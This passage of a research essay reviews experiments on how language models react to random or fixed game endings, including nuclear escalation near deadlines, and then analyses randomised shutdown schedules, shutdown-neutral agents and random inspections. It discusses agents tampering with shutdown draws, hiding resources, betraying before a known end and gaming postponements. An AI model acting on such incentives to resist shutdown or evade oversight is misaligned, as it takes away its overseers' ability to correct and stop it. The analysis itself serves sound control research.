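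Gemini's smaller drop, from 85% to 77% as the hazard rate rose from 10% to 25%, is also weak evidence about the hazard rate's effect. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies gained or lost copies. In another tournament with a 10% hazard rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 92.5% of the time against mostly language models, so changing the opponents made a difference of 7 percentage points, almost as much as raising the hazard rate. The collapse at 75% is far too large to dismiss on these grounds.

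The models' explanations suggest that Gemini took account of the ending. Two language models checked a tenth of the explanations for mentions of how long the match might last. Where the two agreed, they found such mentions in 65% of the explanations from Google's models at a hazard rate of 10%, 55% at 25% and 99% at 75%. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 58%, 43% and three out of ten. The figures at 10% and 25% also cover two older models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

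In one match, Gemini was told that there was a 75% chance of the match ending after each round, but it mistakenly calculated an expected length of four rounds, which would be correct for a 25% chance. It then cooperated, although the true expected length was 1.3 rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from cases like this that the written reasoning shapes the decision. Gemini's choice does follow from its mistaken calculation, but a single example can't show how often decisions follow from the written reasoning.

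These tournaments test how models respond to different constant hazard rates, but they don't directly test whether behaviour changes during a match. A model with a stationary policy could cooperate throughout at a hazard rate of 10% and defect throughout at 75%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that behaviour changed little over most of a match. At a hazard rate of 10%, when both players had cooperated in the previous round, Gemini cooperated again 99.2% of the time. But only about 9% of the moves after the opening one come after round 20, so a defection rate of almost one in ten in those late rounds could account for the whole 0.8%. A breakdown by round would show whether defection rose late in the match.

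The matches were not quite memoryless either, because none could run past 30 rounds. At a hazard rate of 10%, about 4.7% of matches reach this cap. Payne and Alloui-Cros list the chance of ending, but not the cap, among the prompt's contents, so the models apparently didn't know about it. Theory predicts unravelling between fully rational players who know about such a cap. The prompt also showed at most 20 earlier moves, so from round 21 on a model could not count exactly how long the match had lasted.

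### A stated length against a continuation probability

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six language models repeat Dal Bó's experiment on fixed and random endings. On average, the models cooperated more when told a continuation probability than when told a fixed length. They cooperated 38% of the time at a continuation probability of 3/4 and 24% of the time in games of exactly four rounds.

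The shortest games suggest a different explanation for this pattern than for Dal Bó's similar result with people. A game with a continuation probability of zero is the same as a one-round game, and Dal Bó's students cooperated about 10% of the time under either description. The models cooperated 33% of the time when told that the continuation probability was zero, and 16% when told that there would be one round.

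| Model | Exactly one round | Continuation probability 0 | Exactly four rounds | Continuation probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 31.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 21.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 100% | 30.5% | 98.7% |
| o1 | 0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 62.5% | 40.6% | 65.9% |

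The two Claude models account for almost all of the gap between the one-round descriptions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future may prompt models to cooperate even when the rules allow no further round. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 68-point gap in the longer games is hardly larger than the 62.5-point gap between two descriptions of the same game, so its behaviour is not good evidence that a random ending itself encourages cooperation. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more with a fixed length of four rounds than with a random ending of the same mean length.

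The models also responded little to the size of the continuation probability. As it rose from 0 to 3/4, average cooperation increased by less than 5 percentage points among the models and by about 28 among Dal Bó's students. Each model's one-round figures come from only 32 choices. The comparison also averages over whole games, so it can't show whether a model defected mainly in the fourth round or equally in all four.

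In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) also used both kinds of ending. Some of their prisoner's dilemmas lasted 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The paper doesn't report separate results for the two, and the difference in mean length, 50 rounds versus 20, would have made a direct comparison difficult.

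### A benchmark that never mentioned its ending

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own benchmark in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. The first version described a repeated prisoner's dilemma that ended at random between rounds 7 and 15, with the upper limit known to the players. This would have been a jittered deadline. If all nine lengths were equally likely, the hazard rate would have risen from 1/9 in round 7 to 1 in round 15.

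The transcripts showed, however, that every game had lasted 15 rounds and that the prompts gave the current round number but no information about the game's length. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their comparison of the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection, which applies only if the players know the last possible round.

Recording errors can also create a false end-of-horizon effect. In the original records, cooperation fell to 76%, but much of the fall came from one model, Kimi K2, which often used up its word allowance on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded each empty answer as a defection. Among valid answers from all seven models, cooperation was about 95% in the first two rounds and still just under 90% in rounds 11 to 15. Anyone testing for end effects needs to check for this error, because prompts grow longer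 during a game and technical failures may become more frequent as they do.

The corrected figures still don't show how models respond to a random ending, because each model had to guess the length, as people do in games with a hidden end.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

Deadlines seemed to have a much larger effect in a simulation of nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with the first battlefield use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but showed the models only written descriptions. The more aggressive side generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game at once.

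Nine games were open-ended. The other twelve had a deadline at turn 12, 15 or 20, when the side with more territory won. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175, which corresponds to moving battlefield nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, between a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning before all-out attack. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game.

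Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. These results overlap, because Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline. The samples are also small. If the type of game made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins in twelve games would be split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

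In some games, behaviour changed as the deadline approached. In one with a limit of 20 turns, GPT-5.2 used only conventional forces on turn 18, then ordered several battlefield nuclear strikes on turn 19 with the stated aim of forcing a halt before turn 20. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and here it turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's peaks of 1,000 came from such replacements, after it had chosen options worth 725 and 950. Half of the twelve games with a deadline ended within two turns of it, and the rest ended earlier.

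Payne acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because each deadline came with its own scenario. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that the regime faced destruction and that all options must be considered. Such instructions might provoke escalation even without a deadline. The open-ended scenarios concerned alliances and shifts in the balance of power and contained no comparable threat.

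Payne replies that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the time limit explains the behavior better than the details of the stories do. The best support is a contest over mining rights that had a 15-turn deadline but no threat of national destruction. GPT-5.2's peaks there were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended scenarios. But the side with more territory at turn 15 won all the mining rights, so the stakes differed as well as the timing.

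The models knew that even the open-ended games would stop after 40 turns at most, and two games lasted that long. In one of them, GPT-5.2 played against itself. One side slowly lost territory throughout, but neither escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. A known last turn was therefore not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate further, at least against an equally restrained opponent.

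The other 40-turn game was between Claude and GPT-5.2. On the final turn, Claude announced that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, but instead threatened the other side's cities. In the reasoning Payne quotes, Claude cites a catastrophic military position and doesn't mention that the game was about to end.

Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame as well as the scenario. This is sensible even though the cause of GPT-5.2's change is uncertain, because a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have expected the model to be very restrained. To isolate the effect of the deadline, an experimenter would have to keep the scenario and stakes the same and change only the number of turns.

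### The missing test of a rising hazard rate

No published experiment appears to have compared how language models behave under a constant hazard rate with how they behave under a real jittered deadline or a gradually rising hazard rate. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies endless games in which each agent has a fixed discount factor, which is equivalent to a constant hazard rate. In the experiments, copies of a small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play each other in five repeated games. Kang tests whether play settles into an equilibrium, not whether it changes as an end becomes more likely.

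The test suggested earlier for people, played against a computer that uses the grim strategy, would be easy to run with language models. Suppose a player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 11 for defecting against a cooperator. The critical hazard is then (3 − 1)/(11 − 1), or 0.2. The table gives the best policy under three endings, and what a model would do if it mistook the average length for a deadline.

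| Ending announced to the model | Best policy | Policy if the model treats the mean length as a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 rounds | Defect only in round 20 | Defect in round 20 |
| Equally likely to end in any round from 1 to 20 | Defect from round 17 | Defect at about round 10 or 11 |
| Constant hazard rate of 2/21, with a mean of 10.5 rounds | Never defect | Defect at about round 10 or 11 |

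(In the second row, the model could also defect in round 16 without loss.)

Language models are easier than people to test in late rounds. To see what a person does in round 17, an experimenter has to wait for a game that lasts that long, and by then the players may have stopped cooperating. A model that keeps no memory between prompts can start in round 17, with a made-up record of 16 rounds of mutual cooperation. The experimenter can ask the same question thousands of times and change only the round number or the announced ending. A round-by-round record would make the prompt longer in later rounds, which could affect the answers, so the record could be a single sentence saying that both players have always cooperated.

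The results of Zheng and colleagues show that experiments need to control for wording. The experimenter could describe the 20-round game both as a fixed length and as a list of continuation probabilities, which would be 1 after each of the first 19 rounds and 0 after the 20th. If the model behaved differently under the two descriptions, the difference would come from the wording. As with human players, it would also help to ask the model how likely it thinks another round is.

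None of the models in the studies above is newer than spring 2026. Cooperation changed so much between the model generations Affonso tested that a developer would need to repeat such a test for each new model.

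## Designing a randomised shutdown schedule

An operator who must eventually shut down an AI agent can fix the date, vary it randomly around a set point, or decide at random at each step whether to stop. Suppose the operator mainly wants the agent's behaviour not to depend on the date, but also cares how widely lifetimes vary and whether there is a guaranteed latest end. The table compares four schedules, each with a mean lifetime of about 100 steps.

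| Schedule | Dependence on the clock | Range that holds about 80% of lifetimes | Latest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at step 100 | Strong, and easy to predict | Every run lasts 100 steps | Step 100 |
| Uniform window, steps 51 to 150 | Strong, but starts earlier and affects fewer runs | 61 to 140 | Step 150 |
| Geometric, h = 0.01 | None | 11 to 230 | None |
| Geometric, h = 0.01, capped at step 500 | Only for plans that could run into the cap | 11 to 230 | Step 500 |

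The geometric schedule does best on the first count and worst on the other two. One run in a hundred ends at the first step, half have ended by step 69, and about 5% last beyond step 300. If the operator starts 1,000 agents, the longest run should last about 745 steps. With a constant hazard rate, the mean lifetime determines the whole distribution, so the operator can't narrow this spread without also shortening the mean.

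A guaranteed opening period would prevent very short runs, but it would make the agent's choices depend partly on the time step again. If the agent can't be stopped in the first 20 steps, it should prefer 1.005 units at the next step to 1 unit now during that period, but prefer the 1 unit now afterwards. Saving the agent's work after every step is a better way to deal with short runs, because a successor can then continue the task. An agent that cares only about whether the task gets done therefore loses less when it is shut down.

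### Drawing the end one step at a time

The operator can draw the whole lifetime at the start or decide at random after each step whether to stop. Lifetimes have the same distribution either way. But a lifetime drawn in advance is stored as a date in a file or a calendar, and an agent that finds the date then has a fixed deadline. Drawing at each step leaves no date to find, unless a program generates all the random numbers from a stored starting value, in which case anyone with that value can calculate the date.

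The draw should come after the agent has acted. If the agent learns the result first, it knows when it is taking its last step. A warning has the same effect, because an agent that gets five steps to tidy up has a fixed deadline, however random the date of the warning. The operator could instead have separate software close files and hand over unfinished work.

Shutdown may be possible only at certain hours, perhaps because a member of staff has to be present. Suppose the operator draws once a day, at 9 a.m., with a 10% chance of stopping. An agent that can have 1 unit now or 1.05 units in an hour should usually wait. In the last hour before the draw, however, waiting has an expected value of only 0.945 units, so the agent should take the 1 unit. This deadline recurs every morning until the run ends. Hourly draws with a 0.44% chance of stopping give the same 10% daily risk, and the expected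 value of waiting is then about 1.045 units at every hour.

The operator must also decide what counts as a step. A hazard rate of 1% per minute means a 1% chance that the run ends during a one-minute decision and a 4.9% chance during a five-minute one. This is harmless if the time needed depends only on the decision, since the agent can count slowness against an option. But the same decision may take longer late in a run, for example because the agent must read a growing record of its earlier work. An agent offered 1 unit now or 1.03 units after its next decision should then wait early in the run, when decisions take one minute, but take the 1 unit later, when they take five.

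Making one draw per decision solves this problem, but the agent could then pack ten actions into one decision and face one draw instead of ten. Draws per minute are therefore safer if the agent controls how much it does in each decision. Otherwise, draws per decision are safer.

### Other ways in which a run can end

A run may also end because a customer cancels, money runs out or a computer fails. If another cause has a hazard rate of g_t and is independent of the operator's draws, the total hazard rate is

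1 − (1 − h_t)(1 − g_t)

The total chance of stopping at each step has to be constant, so a constant operator hazard rate h_t isn't enough if the chance of a cancellation, g_t, changes. The operator can compensate by adjusting h_t, but only if they can estimate g_t and it stays below the intended total. For example, if g_t rises from 0.5% to 1.5% per step during a run and the intended total is 2%, h_t should fall from about 1.5% to 0.5%.

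A spending limit is harder to offset because it acts as a cap. If the agent's budget pays for exactly 200 steps and the hazard rate is 1%, 13.5% of runs reach the 200th step. Task completion, by contrast, depends on the agent's own progress. A stationary policy can act differently with one page left to write than with fifty, because these are different states.

Retirement dates for whole models are usually public. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Before giving notice, it lists only the earliest possible retirement date. That date is 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. It was 15 October 2026 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was still active in early December with no retirement date. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027.

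OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialised versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. For example, it gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December. OpenAI's API has an optional field for a model's shutdown date, so an agent with access to the API could look up the date in a single request.

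These policies give customers time to move to another model, and they create an uncertain wait followed by a fixed deadline. Before an announcement, a Claude model that knows the policy can normally expect at least 60 more days, and afterwards it can work out how many days remain. This hardly matters to an agent whose runs last a few hours, but it could matter to one that works for months or has goals that extend beyond a single run. Retirement may also not be permanent, since Anthropic has committed to preserving model weights and hopes to make past models available again.

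An operator can keep most runs from reaching the announced retirement date by starting no new ones after the announcement. If runs have a constant hazard rate and last six days on average, a run started just before a 60-day notice has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting until the retirement date.

### Choosing the rate

The hazard rate should be below the critical hazard of every harmful short-term act the agent might consider. For an agent that earns v per step, an act worth G has a critical hazard of v/G, as calculated earlier. If the operator expects such acts to be worth 20v, 50v and 80v, the largest has the lowest critical hazard, 1/80 or 0.0125, so a rate of 0.01 is low enough for all three.

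The operator should leave a wide margin, since even a slight underestimate of the largest temptation can lead to a betrayal in every run. A rate of 0.005 would deter any betrayal worth less than 200v, but the mean lifetime would then be 200 steps, and about 5% of runs would last beyond step 600.

The agent's discounting of future rewards lowers the maximum shutdown rate the operator can use. If the agent values rewards at the next step 1% less than rewards now, its effective continuation probability is 0.99(1 − h), where h is the operator's shutdown rate per step. For a critical hazard of 0.0125, h must then be below about 0.0025, so the mean lifetime must be more than about 400 steps.

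Setting the hazard rate too high makes the agent short-sighted at every step. At a rate of 0.01, giving up one unit of reward now is worthwhile only if it brings at least 1.11 units ten steps later. At 0.2, it must bring at least 9.3 units, so the agent has little reason to test its software or keep records for later use.

A very low hazard rate has a different drawback, because it can make harmful long-term investments worthwhile. Suppose the agent can spend v on hiding resources that will be worth 1.5v to it 50 steps later. The plan is worthwhile if the rate is below about 0.008. To deter both this plan and the betrayal worth 80v, the operator has to choose a rate between 0.008 and 0.0125. If the hidden resources were worth 2v, the rate would have to be above about 0.0138, and no constant rate would deter both.

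### Objections to relying on a random schedule

An agent with a random end still has an incentive to avoid shutdown. At a hazard rate of 0.01, an agent that earns v per step can expect 100v whenever it is still running. Halving the rate would raise this to 200v, so the agent would gain from tampering with the draws if doing so reduced its reward by less than 100v. This incentive is the same at every step, which makes it easier to detect in early tests.

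In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) give a more general argument about agents in unfamiliar situations. Suppose that shutting down gives a reward once, while another state gives a reward each time the agent returns to it. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping these two rewards makes shutdown a bad choice, provided the agent discounts later rewards only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a one-off reward of 20 for shutting down is better than a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and continuing is worth 200. A low constant hazard rate is equivalent to slight discounting, so the argument applies to a patient agent under a random schedule.

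Researchers dispute how likely such an agent is in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Krakovna and Kramar treat all rewards that fit the training data as equally likely. In Thorstad's example, an agent that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of related theorems by Turner and colleagues. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

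Thorstad also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people has a reason to comply. This argument is weaker when shutdowns are random. An agent that knows a coin toss caused the shutdown learns nothing from it about whether its work is harmful, and may reasonably think the work is worth finishing. Operators therefore need a separate way to stop an agent when something is wrong, and should make clear which kind of shutdown is happening.

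The theorem also does not cover an agent that can influence the hazard rate, which an agent could do without attacking the software that makes the draws. For example, if staff sometimes postpone a shutdown because the agent is in the middle of something important, the agent gains by always having something important under way. The operator can reduce this influence by running the draws on a separate machine and allowing no postponements. Records of the draws also help detect interference. In 10,000 draws at 1%, about 100 should end a run, with a standard deviation of about 10, so a count below 70 would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

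Operators may also need a certain end date, for legal reasons or because their computers are needed elsewhere. They can then add a cap late enough that few runs come near it, while keeping the hazard rate below the critical hazard h*. If the operator wants at most a share ε of runs to reach the cap, it must come no earlier than about

ln(1/ε) / h*

With a critical hazard of 0.0125, a cap of about 550 steps is needed to limit the share of runs that reach it to one in a thousand. An operator who can allow only 300 steps must either accept that at least 2.3% of runs will reach the cap or choose a hazard rate at which the agent betrays immediately. Keeping the cap secret is a poor fix, because an agent that suspects a hidden deadline may act on that suspicion.

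### Training agents not to care how long they run

A random schedule changes the agent's situation, whereas Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes changing the agent's preferences. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. In Thornley's sense, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A POST-agent might always choose a ten-step run that earns $5 over a ten-step run that earns $3, but choose at random between any ten-step run and any twenty-step run.

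A POST-agent does not prefer one run to another of a different length, however much either is improved. Ordinary indifference would not be enough, because if an agent valued a short and a long run exactly equally, a slight improvement to the long run would make it prefer that one, and it might then resist shutdown.

When the agent can only influence the probabilities of different run lengths, it doesn't choose at random whether to resist. Thornley also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, someone with no preference among five flavours of ice cream would not bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Together with POST, extended to choices between gambles, this assumption implies *Neutrality*, roughly that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths.

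In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend some effort resisting it.

| Option | Chance that the run lasts only one step | Paperclips if it does | Paperclips if it lasts two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting, whether the run lasts one step or two, so the neutral agent allows it.

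This result depends on resistance leaving the agent worse off at every run length. Thornley argues that it nearly always does, because resistance uses up time and resources. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Another is an agent that can arrange in advance for a robot to block shutdown only after good news. Good news is then more common among long runs, which improves their average result even though good news is no more likely overall. Thornley expects such arrangements to use too many resources to matter much in practice.

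Under some further assumptions, a neutral agent maximises expected utility as if it could not affect how long it will run. The theorem about memoryless endings applies only to agents that really can't. Thornley's proposal could therefore make an agent with some influence over its run length behave as though it had none, which would support a random schedule where the objection about influence is strongest.

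The proposal does not remove end-of-horizon effects by itself. A neutral agent ignores the real probabilities of different lengths but must still choose how much weight to give its results at each length. If it gives equal weight to lengths from 1 to 10, it behaves as it would under a uniform window, and the machine buyer stops investing by step 5. Thornley points out that training could set these weights to match any distribution. With geometric weights, the agent would behave as if the hazard rate were constant, even if the shutdown date were announced, as long as it still thought every length possible. But it would then keep making long-term investments the day before an almost certain shutdown.

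Neutral agents can also be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Theft raises the chance of being stopped before then from 1% to 99%. An agent that maximised expected money would work honestly, because that yields about $100 on average, while stealing yields about $3. The neutral agent steals, because stealing yields more whether it is stopped early ($2 rather than $1) or keeps running ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to avoid theft, which they might not be able to do with an agent that resists shutdown.

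The evidence that training can produce such agents comes largely from simple settings. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tests a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can avoid this penalty only by choosing at random. The method worked for simple agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues later obtained near-optimal results with neural-network agents in grid worlds.

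Thorstad objects that neutrality greatly reduces performance. In one grid world, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral one presses it about half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would let it collect. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily large. This objection is serious if the operator wants the agent to decide how long to work. It is weaker here, because an operator who has already chosen a stopping schedule does not want the agent to extend it.

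### Checking the agent at random times

A random shutdown neither detects misconduct nor punishes it, so an operator may also want to inspect the agent's work. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) study when inspections should be predictable. In their model, a firm's quality is high or low and changes at random, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about its quality. A regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times and can pay for an inspection that reveals the true quality.

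Announced inspections encourage what Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". The firm works hard as the date approaches and has little reason to do so just after it. An agent facing shutdown may instead behave worse as the date approaches, but in both cases behaviour changes because the date is known.

Let r be the interest rate, λ the rate at which quality changes, and k the cost of effort, measured against an income of 1 for a firm with a perfect reputation. If τ is the time until the next inspection, the firm makes full effort when, at every moment,

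E[e^(−(r+λ)τ)] ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ

If the regulator cares only about the firm's incentives and wants to spend as little as possible, the best policy is to inspect at random at the constant rate

m* = (r + λ) q/(1 − q)

Suppose r is 0.1 per year, λ is 0.4 per year and k is 0.4. Then q is 0.5, so random inspections every two years on average are enough. Inspections on fixed dates would have to happen every 1.39 years, because the incentive must be strong enough even just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The incentive is then stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. Random inspections at a constant rate therefore cost about 26% less over time.

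This result assumes that the regulator gains nothing from the information itself. If the information matters most, for instance because it helps parents choose schools, Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best, since an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little that is new. If both information and incentives matter, the best policy may start with a quiet period, followed by some chance of an immediate inspection and then a constant inspection rate. With the figures above and a quiet period of six months, that chance would be about 28%. Fixed dates are also best for a regulator who cares only about incentives but is impatient, with a discount rate above r + λ.

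The best inspection rate need not be constant if the inspections themselves can change. In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), an employer chooses both the precision and the frequency of inspections. To keep a worker making an effort, the best inspections are designed to detect rare bad news that leads to immediate dismissal, and they become more precise and less frequent over time.

If an operator shuts an agent down after a failed inspection, the agent's conduct affects its hazard rate. If inspections are accurate, an agent that always behaves well still faces only the constant rate of random shutdown. But the threat of being shut down for failing would not deter a neutral agent of the kind Thornley proposes, for the same reason that the risk of shutdown doesn't stop it from stealing. Inspecting such an agent would help mainly by showing the operator what to correct in retraining.
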